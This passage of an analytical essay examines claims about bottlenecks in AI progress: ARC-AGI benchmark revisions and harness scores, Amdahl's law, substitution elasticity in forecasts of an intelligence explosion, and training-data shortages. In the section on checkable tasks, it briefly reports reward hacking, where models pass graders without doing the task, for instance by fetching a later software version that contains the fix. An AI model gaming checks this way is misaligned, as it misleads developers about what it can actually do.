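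Patel's argument doesn't depend on the revenue figure, though, because he can point out that models don't yet do most office jobs from start to finish. The figures are stronger evidence against his view that models are becoming "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". He expected them to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, yet two companies were already earning at a rate of more than $100 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue may not stay ahead of the pace he expected. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, since the company's quarterly growth fell from more than 140% to about 47%.

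### Lakatos's rule and the ARC-AGI puzzles

The rule that the blogger gus1365199 takes from Lakatos favours revisions that lead to new, checkable predictions. The writer, who teaches a graduate seminar, compares a legitimate revision to a false summit, where a climber reaches what looked like the top and sees more mountain behind it. When the seminar discussed whether chatbots can be friends, a student with close online friendships realised she had always assumed that she and her friends would meet if one of them travelled nearby, which no chatbot can do. She hadn't known she held this standard until chatbots nearly met all her others.

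ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks, is gus1365199's main example of legitimate revision. It began with the AI researcher François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By that definition, great skill at one game is little evidence of intelligence if it took millions of practice games to acquire. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

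| Version | Released | What its makers wanted to test | Scores of the best systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Working out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples | About 5% at first; about 80% in late 2024; 98% in 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | Reading symbols, combining several rules, choosing which rule applies | Close to human level after about a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning | Under 1% at first; 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026 |

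ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions. Players have to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score rewards players who learn with few moves. For each level, the formula divides the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, an AI that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 gets 1%, and one that beats the person gets no bonus. Because the score depends on efficiency as well as levels solved, a system that solved every level with 26% more actions than the human baseline would score about 63%.

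The human baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary person would score well below 100%. OpenAI later estimated from game records that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

Each new version includes a prediction that people will do well and current AI will do badly. This is a weak prediction, because designers can keep looking for such puzzles until they find some. Before the launch, researchers at ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, also made a riskier prediction. They expected that AI would need many more actions than people even when it solved a game. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports both the expectation and its failure. The researchers now think that once the leading models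 understand a game, they generally play about as efficiently as people do.

By Lakatos's rule, this counts in ARC Prize's favour as a research programme, because its researchers made a prediction that could fail and reported the failure when it came. The failure is also evidence against their idea of what still separated machines from people.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes a model each new screen and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses and published both scores on the day OpenAI launched the model.

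The standard harness gives models from every company the same simple interface. A model can carry forward the notes it chooses to write, but it loses the private reasoning behind them. Astra scored 62.7% with this harness. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the history when it gets too long. Astra scored 99.9% with it, at a cost of about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Astra still scored 96.7% when ARC Prize turned its reasoning setting down to "none", so memory mattered far more than extra thinking time.

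OpenAI had complained about the standard harness five weeks before the launch. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its researchers reported that under this harness an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again at every move and could no longer see its oldest moves as the record grew. When they kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarised the history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. They argued that benchmarks should use these settings because customers do.

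ARC Prize kept the harness simple because people who build one for a particular game can supply much of the intelligence themselves. In a test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a hand-built harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. But that concern doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains general memory features that any developer can use and no advice about particular games. ARC Prize now uses the standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the adapter to show what a model can do with the memory its maker designed for it. It will report results from both, though it believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

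People have accused each side of moving the bar. They say OpenAI lowered it by promoting the 99.9% score. The most widely shared comparison set that score against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still an enormous jump, and admits that the site's earlier coverage made the mistake. It also quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under new conditions until the score improves.

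That charge is hard to support for the harness, because OpenAI made its case publicly before the launch, using a model that still scored only 38.3% with the better settings. The charge is more convincing for AGI, which OpenAI itself defines in terms of economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its benchmark of professional tasks. Announcing AGI based on puzzle games would replace a hard standard with an easier one.

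ARC Prize faces the opposite charge, that it is moving the goalposts. Astra scored almost perfectly on its ARC-AGI-3 test, yet the foundation is "not claiming that it is AGI" and is already considering new benchmarks for open-ended invention and for AI that improves itself. But its researchers said when they launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so they haven't changed their position. They also accept that Astra has passed the test, and they describe its results as a major milestone.

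### What would refute the argument

The main reply to these arguments is that someone who can always find another missing ability can never be proved wrong. Such a person has to say in advance what would change their mind.

Kalaitzidis writes that people should reject his method if ordinary benchmarks predict how systems behave in new situations at least as well as tests designed his way. This condition leaves his claim open to evidence, which protects him from an obvious objection to his interest in the mechanism inside a system. A critic who cared only about mechanism could dismiss any performance, as the "blind search" critics did with Deep Blue.

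ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that definition, the series should end when its designers can no longer find anything that people learn more efficiently than machines. This gives the series a stopping point, but a vague one, because the designers might fail to find such a skill only because they hadn't looked hard enough.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and took some credit for its success. He has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and Astra had kept track of the games in a compact notation of its own. He still expects "loads of problems with open-ended real world tasks". That prediction has a clear direction, but it doesn't specify how many problems would count as "loads". He could make it testable by choosing 20 such tasks and naming the failure rate below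 which he would admit he was wrong.

Patel meets the demand only in part. His standard of automating 95% of knowledge-work jobs is high and fairly clear, and he thinks the main missing ability is continual learning. He would be wrong about that if models took over most office jobs without it. But he also predicts that by 2030, after progress on continual learning, he will be saying that AI still needs "X, Y, and Z". Until he says what X, Y, and Z are, no result could count against that prediction.

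Patel's record does support a cautious forecast, however. He lists three abilities that he once thought would be enough for AGI, and none was. Given three failures out of three, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next such ability won't be enough either at 80% ((3 + 1)/(3 + 2)). That number deserves little weight, because the list is short and Patel chose it himself. It also doesn't conflict with Amodei's view that models will probably overcome the next obstacle, since they did acquire all three abilities.

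## The case that the scarcest part sets the pace

Models acquired the three abilities that Patel once thought would be enough to automate office work, yet they still can't do most office jobs from start to finish. This is to be expected if a job is a system of linked parts, because improving some parts achieves little until the scarcest one improves too. On this view, ordinary progress meets one bottleneck after another, so a new bottleneck doesn't have to mean that AI is about to stall or that the old tests were bad.

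### Reverse salients

In military language, a reverse salient is a stretch of front line that has fallen behind the rest. The historian Thomas Hughes borrowed the term when he studied how electrical systems developed, because progress often stalled on a single technical or social problem. For example, early direct-current networks could not carry power economically much more than a mile, and better generators or lamps did not extend that range.

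Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton business school, applied the idea to AI in *The Shape of AI* (One Useful Thing, December 2025). He starts by observing that AI is very good at some tasks and poor at others that people find no harder. In one of his examples, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which pool the medical studies on a question. The work took two days instead of about 12 work-years, and the model was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data. These gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but an expert still had to take part because of them.

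Mollick's example of a sudden jump is slide presentations. Chatbots had been able to summarise a book well for more than a year, but they made slides by writing code, and the results were dull. Then Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw legible text, and Google's NotebookLM began producing each slide as a single picture, which bypassed the problem of building slides in code. The summaries were no better, but they had become much more useful for presentations. Mollick admits that the pictures had flaws and that users couldn't yet edit them.

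The size of such a jump depends on how much the other parts can handle. In the earlier example of programmers reviewing a model's fixes, tripling the number of reviewers raised output only from 8 fixes a day to 20, because the model could produce no more than 20. Someone who watched only the output would see a long stall and then a leap. A stall is therefore weak evidence that a technology is near its limit, and a leap is weak evidence that removing the next bottleneck will bring another leap.

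Mollick advises people to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks. This is hard because some part is always the scarcest, and people often recognise a bottleneck only once it has gone. Mollick suggests candidates for the next bottleneck, including memory, learning in real time and acting in the physical world.

### Amdahl's law

A formula named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl gives the gain from speeding up only part of a job. Let the whole job take one unit of time, and let *p* be the share of that time spent on the part that can go faster. If that part runs *s* times faster, it takes *p*/*s*, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new time gives:

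speed-up = 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a job takes ten hours and AI does eight hours' worth of it 10 times faster. Those eight hours shrink to 48 minutes, so the job takes 2.8 hours, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other two hours would remain, so the job could never be done more than 5 times faster.

The formula also shows how a bottleneck moves. The slow part took 20% of the time at the start, but after the speed-up it takes 71% of the new total. Making AI another 10 times faster would raise the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8, while doubling the speed of the slow part would raise it to 5.6.

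In the Cochrane example, 12 work-years is about 3,000 working days, so finishing in two days is a 1,500-fold speed-up. If a person had to spend just 1% of the original time on the leftover problems, that would add 30 days, and the speed-up would fall to about 94-fold. The 1% is assumed, but it shows how a small amount of remaining work can remove most of a large speed-up. A 94-fold speed-up would still transform the work, so progress can be fast despite a bottleneck.

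*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI systems that improve AI. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even a perfect improvement to that process would only halve the total. Progress would accelerate for a while and then stall, which the paper calls a growth spurt. A spurt can also end because a process has little room to improve. For example, a routine that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

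More capable AI can raise the maximum speed-up by taking over more of the job. If AI could do 90% of the work in the ten-hour example instead of 80%, the maximum would double from 5 times to 10 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research using a similar distinction. Greater efficiency lets the same computing power do more research work, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only humans can do.

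### Elasticity of substitution

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow work has to be done in full. In practice, people can often use more of something plentiful to save on something scarce, as when researchers plan an experiment carefully so they don't have to run it twice. Economists measure how easily this works with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for combining two inputs, *A* and *B*, into output *Y* is:

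*Y* = (½*A*^ρ + ½*B*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The halves give both inputs equal weight. Suppose *A* and *B* both start at 1, so *Y* is also 1, and *A* then rises to 100 while *B* stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 2. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and output is (5 + 0.5)², or about 30.

| σ | ρ | Output when *A* rises 100-fold | Output when *A* rises 1,000-fold | Highest possible output with *B* fixed |
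|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 266 | None |

The row for σ = 0.5 is Amdahl's law with *p* set to one half. At σ = 0 the inputs can't replace each other, and the smaller one sets the output, as with the model and its reviewers. When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and output has a ceiling because *A*^ρ shrinks toward zero as *A* grows, leaving only the term for *B*. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and there is no ceiling.

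Two people can therefore agree that AI is improving quickly and still disagree about what will follow. Someone who thinks σ is 0.5 expects a hundredfold increase in AI's contribution to double output, and a second hundredfold increase to add nothing noticeable. Someone who thinks σ is 2 expects an enormous gain from each increase.

### Weak links in the economy

The economist Charles Jones calls the tasks that hold back output "weak links". In 2019, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled AI as the latest stage of automation. They found that bottlenecks could limit its effect on growth, but growth could still become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build on that model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, which makes every task essential.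 In the simplest version of their formula, if every task but one could be done in infinite amounts, total output would equal the output of that one task.

In the journal version of *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones notes that people now have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than they did in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix (a standard operation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

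Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the broad pattern of past automation, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, compared with roughly 2% over the past 150 years. If AI makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Real incomes can't be infinite, so this result indicates only runaway growth, which happens in the model only once the last weak links have been automated.

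These simulations are speculative, and the paper is a preliminary draft. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks businesses automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". Their results also depend on the assumption that σ is below 1, which many AI researchers dispute. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks disagreement over weak links largely explains why economists expect much smaller effects from AI than people in the industry do.

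Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may bring dangers sooner even as they delay benefits. An attacker can succeed by breaking a single link, while producing something requires every link to work.

### Computing as a limit on AI research

The dispute over σ matters a great deal for AI research itself. Researchers need ideas and code, and computing power to test them. If AI systems took over the thinking, research labour could grow enormously while shortages of chips and electricity limited computing power.

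*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, assuming that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems. The leading companies employ thousands of researchers, so research labour would grow roughly a thousandfold. If labour and computing power had equal weight, the table implies that research would run twice as fast at σ = 0.5 and 266 times as fast at σ = 2, where a higher σ means that one can more easily replace the other.

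In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ by looking at how firms respond to prices. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and firms respond by using 2% more computing per researcher, σ is 2. If they barely change that ratio, σ is close to zero.

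They tried this with two measures of the scarce input. One is the raw amount of computing, and the other is the number of experiments a firm can run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments become more expensive as the models grow, even if chips get cheaper.

| Data used | σ for raw computing | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
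| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Labour and computing look like strong substitutes when the estimate uses raw computing, but like strong complements when it uses near-frontier experiments. The main estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

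Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. But in the last row, the estimate for raw computing falls to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. At equal weights, that would still let research run up to about 325 times faster. However, it means that even the optimistic approach doesn't reliably show that the inputs are substitutes.

The data are also weak. Firms rarely disclose how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to work other than final training runs. Because the method relies on changes over time, a constant error in the ratio would not affect the results, but a ratio that changed over the years would.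 A changing ratio would distort the second approach most, because assuming a fixed one implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

Choosing between the two approaches is partly an engineering question about whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, but others appear only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves performance greatly in large training runs but only slightly in small ones, so a laboratory that could run only small tests might have overlooked it.

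Whitfill and Wu also work out what σ means for an "intelligence explosion", in which AI keeps accelerating its own improvement with no extra hardware. If σ is above 1, this is possible as long as research returns outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit. An explosion would then require discoveries to make further discoveries so much easier that even a fixed group of human researchers would eventually set one off, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

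### Davidson's objections

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought explains why he thinks computing is a weaker limit than economic estimates suggest. He argues that estimates of σ from other parts of the economy, such as 0.7 for American manufacturing, usually come from situations in which the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while a software intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Those estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, but don't cover the effect of making them smarter or faster.

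He is right that small changes reveal little. In the formula above, doubling *A* raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2. A hundredfold increase would make the two values of σ easy to tell apart, but nobody has seen one. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Managers would have to judge quite precisely to tell 33% from 46%. They also propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, which would be more reliable but expensive.

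Davidson also argues that better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Under Whitfill and Wu's second approach, however, the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't increase if better algorithms also make the largest models bigger in effective terms. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms have kept improving. That is good evidence against a σ of zero, because extra researchers could not then have made up for the missing experiments. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same period and could have made up for part of the loss.

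Davidson's last argument is that low values of σ imply implausibly low ceilings on how much AI research can speed up. At σ = 0.71, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make progress only about 6 times faster. Davidson thinks the ceiling must be at least 10, because such researchers could choose better experiments, stop failures early and optimise every part of the process. This is his judgement after discussions with AI researchers, and nobody has measured the ceiling. He therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1, a range in which limited computing power would barely slow the early stages of an explosion but could matter a lot later.

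Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already contributes enough to its own development to keep progress accelerating. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times more efficient raises the index by about 6.5 points. For progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, those 6.5 points must in turn multiply research effort by 2.7, or about 15% per point.

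They estimate that the recent figure is about 9% per point, based on a report from Anthropic's engineers that Claude made them 4 times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since a time when AI had no clear effect, and 16 successive gains of 9% multiply to about 4. But they think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, and a survey by METR found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Even a gain of 2 times would imply only about 4% per point.

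So AI probably isn't yet driving a self-sustaining acceleration, though its contribution is rising. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Whether AI's contribution keeps rising depends partly on σ, because stronger models would add less and less if researchers were waiting for computing. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence on that point inconclusive.

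### Reorganising around a shortage

The main criticism of the scarcest-part view is that it assumes people keep working in the same way. When an input runs short, people look for methods that use less of it. Finding them takes time, so σ should be higher over years than over months. Davidson cites a 2003 hypothesis by Charles Jones that when workers suddenly become plentiful, firms can't use them well with the equipment they have, but gradually invent ways to do so. Short-run estimates of σ between labour and capital are often around 0.5, while a σ of 1 fits long-run growth well. With these values in the formula, a hundredfold increase in one input would double output at first and raise it tenfold once firms had adjusted.

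Jones and Tonetti's own model allows for this, because a machine can replace a person within a task even though different tasks can't easily replace each other. A farm still has to till its soil, but a tractor can replace a worker with a hoe. They calculate that about 87% of American businesses' productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared if they had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with machines still improving at the tasks they already did. Weak links therefore severely limited what businesses could gain from any fixed way of working, and most of their growth came from changing how they worked.

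Decades of gradual automation don't show how quickly AI research could adapt. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise it in days or weeks. They could certainly propose new methods that quickly, but testing those methods may need the same scarce computing power, and large training runs can take three months or more. They might get around this by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go. Some delays also lie outside AI research, such as the time needed to recruit and monitor patients in a drug trial.

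Anyone who claims there is a bottleneck should therefore say how long they expect it to last. "Computing limits AI research" could be true for the next six months and still be a poor basis for a five-year forecast. A sceptic who expects the limit to last five years has to explain why researchers won't find a method that needs less computing in that time. An optimist has to explain how they could find one without running experiments that need more computing than they have.

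## Did training data run out?

The claim that AI will run short of training text is easier to check than most bottleneck claims because it came with dates. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI forecast that developers would soon use up the good text that people have written. In 2024, they revised the forecast to a later date, and developers have since found several ways to get by with less new text.

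The forecasts build on scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to many small training runs to predict how a larger model will do. The formula predicts a loss, a score for how badly the model guesses the next piece of text. The best-known one, called Chinchilla after a DeepMind model, is:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the part of the loss that comes from the unpredictability of language itself. The other letters are constants. More chips allow a larger *N*, which shrinks the middle term. But if *D* stops growing, the loss can't fall below *E* + *B*/*D*^β, no matter how many chips a developer buys.

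### Two forecasts

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) estimated the stock of high-quality text by adding up digitised books, scientific papers and public code. Because such sources made up 30–50% of the datasets that developers considered good, the paper scaled the total up to about 9 trillion words. The largest training dataset already held 2 trillion. Datasets were growing by more than 50% a year, while the stock grew by 4–5%. The paper concluded that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026, though lower-quality text would last until between 2030 and 2050.

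Epoch admitted in a post about the paper that these dates rested on "unrealistic" assumptions that current trends would continue and that nobody would find a much better way to learn from limited data. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) then revised the forecast. It counted data in tokens, the pieces of text a model reads, which average about 0.8 of an English word.

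| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Usable text | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens, counting useful repeats |
| When developers would have used it all | 2024 | 2028, with an 80% chance of a date between 2026 and 2032 |

Most of the increase came from two experimental findings. Carefully filtered web pages can train models better than hand-picked collections, and they are far more plentiful, which multiplied the estimate by 5. Models can also learn from the same text several times, which multiplied it by another 2 to 5. Together these raise the estimate from 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion.

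The estimated stock of text grew about thirtyfold, but the projected date of the shortage moved by only four years, because use grows exponentially. If developers double their datasets every year, thirty times as much text lasts about five years longer. For the same reason, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding private messages and closed social media would delay the shortage by about a year and a half. Using that data would also seriously violate users' privacy.

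Fortune (2024) presented the study as a warning that AI could soon run out of the training data that keeps improving it. The researchers expected developers to overcome the shortage, because scarcity would attract investment in finding alternatives.

The deadline forecast in 2022 has passed, and the estimate behind it was too low. SmolLM2, a small model that appears in the experiments in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), was trained on 11 trillion tokens. That is about the total the 2022 version estimated to exist, though some of SmolLM2's tokens may have been repeats. The range of years in the 2024 forecast has only just begun, and the leading laboratories rarely disclose how much text they use.

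### Repeating the same text

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how much repetition helps. One model read 44 billion tokens four times, and its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a model that read 178 billion different tokens once. They fitted this formula for the amount of fresh text that repeated text is worth:

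*D*′ = *U* + *U* × 15 × (1 − e^(−*R*/15))

*U* is the amount of unique text and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes are worth about 3.7*U* of fresh text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5*U*. No number of passes is worth more than 16*U*.

Even this is too optimistic, because the formula assumes that extra passes never do harm. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that each further pass does more damage than the last, especially to a large model with little text. The model begins to memorise its text instead of learning patterns that apply elsewhere. They used the older formula and their own to choose a model size and number of passes for 500 million tokens and a fixed amount of computing, then trained both models. The older formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, while theirs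 gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The model from their formula predicted new text better. They also found that a stronger penalty on large parameter values reduced the damage from repeated passes by about 70%.

Developers can therefore use computing to make up for some of the missing text, but the amount needed rises steeply. Muennighoff and colleagues cut the loss on 100 million tokens by more than half, using about 7,000 times as much computing as the standard recipe. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) assumed unlimited computing and matched its baseline with about a fifth of the text by repeating the text, using larger models and averaging the predictions of several models. Both results come from datasets many thousands of times smaller than those of leading models. Repetition also can't teach a model facts that are missing from the text.

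### Synthetic data and model collapse

Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. The main objection to it is model collapse, in which models trained on other models' output gradually lose whatever was rare in the human original. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly generates 1,000 new ones. There is a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none of them contains the fact. If the next model is trained only on those documents, the fact is permanently lost, and the model after that will lose other material in the same way.

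This argument is strongest when synthetic text replaces human text in each new generation of models. Roberts and colleagues kept the human text and added machine rewrites of it, such as tutorials and question-and-answer lists. In one experiment, they had only 5 billion tokens of human text, and the rewriting model was the same size as the model being trained and had been trained on the same text. A model with 3 billion parameters got worse after about three passes through the human text, but adding rewrites let it keep improving. The best share of rewrites rose from 13% with a small computing budget to 71% with one eight times larger.

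This means a stronger rewriter wasn't necessary, although the researchers had tuned theirs on 1,000 examples from a more capable model. The experiment tested only one round of rewriting, so it can't rule out collapse over many rounds.

In another experiment, they trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture that included 32% rewrites by SmolLM2. It predicted text better than SmolLM2 on 10 of 16 sources, using about a tenth of the training compute, but did much worse on code, which SmolLM2 had seen far more of. Rewriting can make existing knowledge easier to learn, but the original text has to contain that knowledge.

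### Tasks with answers that a computer can check

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks shows whether an attempt worked, which training text may not. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build or use practice environments. In a typical case, a model gets a copy of a spreadsheet program and is told to summarise revenue by region, and a grader compares each of its many attempts with a reference solution.

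A model can learn from practice only if some of its attempts succeed and some fail, because otherwise nothing distinguishes good attempts from bad ones. Interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success, but at 0.1% the chance is only 6%. So practice can't fully replace text, because the model needs some initial skill, and most of that comes from training on text.

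Graders are another weak point. Models sometimes find a way to score well without doing the task, for example by looking up a later version of the software that already contains the fix. Interviewees said this behavior, known as reward hacking, was a top concern, and that a sound grader takes many rounds of revision.

Most of the evidence about what laboratories now rely on comes from their suppliers, who benefit from saying demand is high. Scale AI, which supplies DeepMind, Meta and Apple, said that reinforcement learning made up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* attributes all of Claude Opus 5.5's improvement over Opus 5 to training done after pretraining, though Anthropic has not confirmed this.

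Scale AI's head of product for environments said that some skills carry over to unfamiliar situations but that there are "fundamental limitations". One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that maths tasks are easy to produce but don't transfer as well to other abilities. A large supply of easily checked problems may therefore do little to improve a model's performance on the parts of a job that are harder to check.

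### Expert time

No program can check whether medical advice is safe and clear, so companies pay experts to write the grading criteria. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes how Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford, asks questions based on cases she has seen, grades the answers against criteria agreed with other doctors, and rewrites the unsafe ones. She works through Mercor, a company that pays some experts hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, and it pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to its experts. These figures come from *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in The Information.

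Barber and Denain heard that one task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and that a convincing copy of a program like Slack can cost about $300,000. Finding experts is apparently easier than managing them. Someone has to catch contractors who hand the work to a chatbot, for example. Several interviewees said quality control was the hardest part of expanding.

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues proposed using spending to recognise a data bottleneck. Laboratories were spending far more on computing than on data, and the researchers expected this to reverse if data became the limit. That has not happened. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on practice environments, while projections put OpenAI's research computing for 2026 at about $19 billion.

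But a cheap input can still be the bottleneck if the expensive one is useless without it. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues this with an estimate for one task. If each attempt costs $7.50 in computing, a model makes 64 attempts per training run, and the developer reuses the task in five runs, the computing costs $2,400. Choosing a worse task to save a few hundred dollars could waste all of that computing. Mechanize sells such tasks, and its result depends heavily on the cost per attempt. At $1 per attempt, the computing would cost only $320, and the task itself could easily cost more.

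### Bypassed or displaced?

Nobody has removed the shortage of human text, since none of these methods adds to what people have written. Developers bypassed it in maths and much of programming, because a model can practise on problems that a computer checks. They displaced it in medicine, law and office work, because progress now depends on experts who can set realistic tasks and judge the answers. The original claim was about AI progress in general, so "displaced" is the better single verdict, though it is provisional because it relies on suppliers' claims that good tasks are now scarce.

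Developers found ways around the shortage, as the forecasters themselves had predicted. This gives some support to people who expect obstacles to AI progress to keep being overcome. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* predicts that the next shortage will be overcome too. It points out that a network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning algorithm can master both games. Similarly, if AI systems invented an algorithm that learns from fewer examples, it would probably work outside the data centre too. Forethought still expects data shortages to slow progress, and nobody has yet shown that AI can invent such an algorithm.

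Someone who thinks the old tests measured too little can reply that the loss was also a poor test. It measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can get better at that without learning to file an expense report. Benchmark scores may mislead too, because laboratories can buy practice tasks that resemble the benchmarks. Scores raised this way would make the data shortage look more fully solved than it is.

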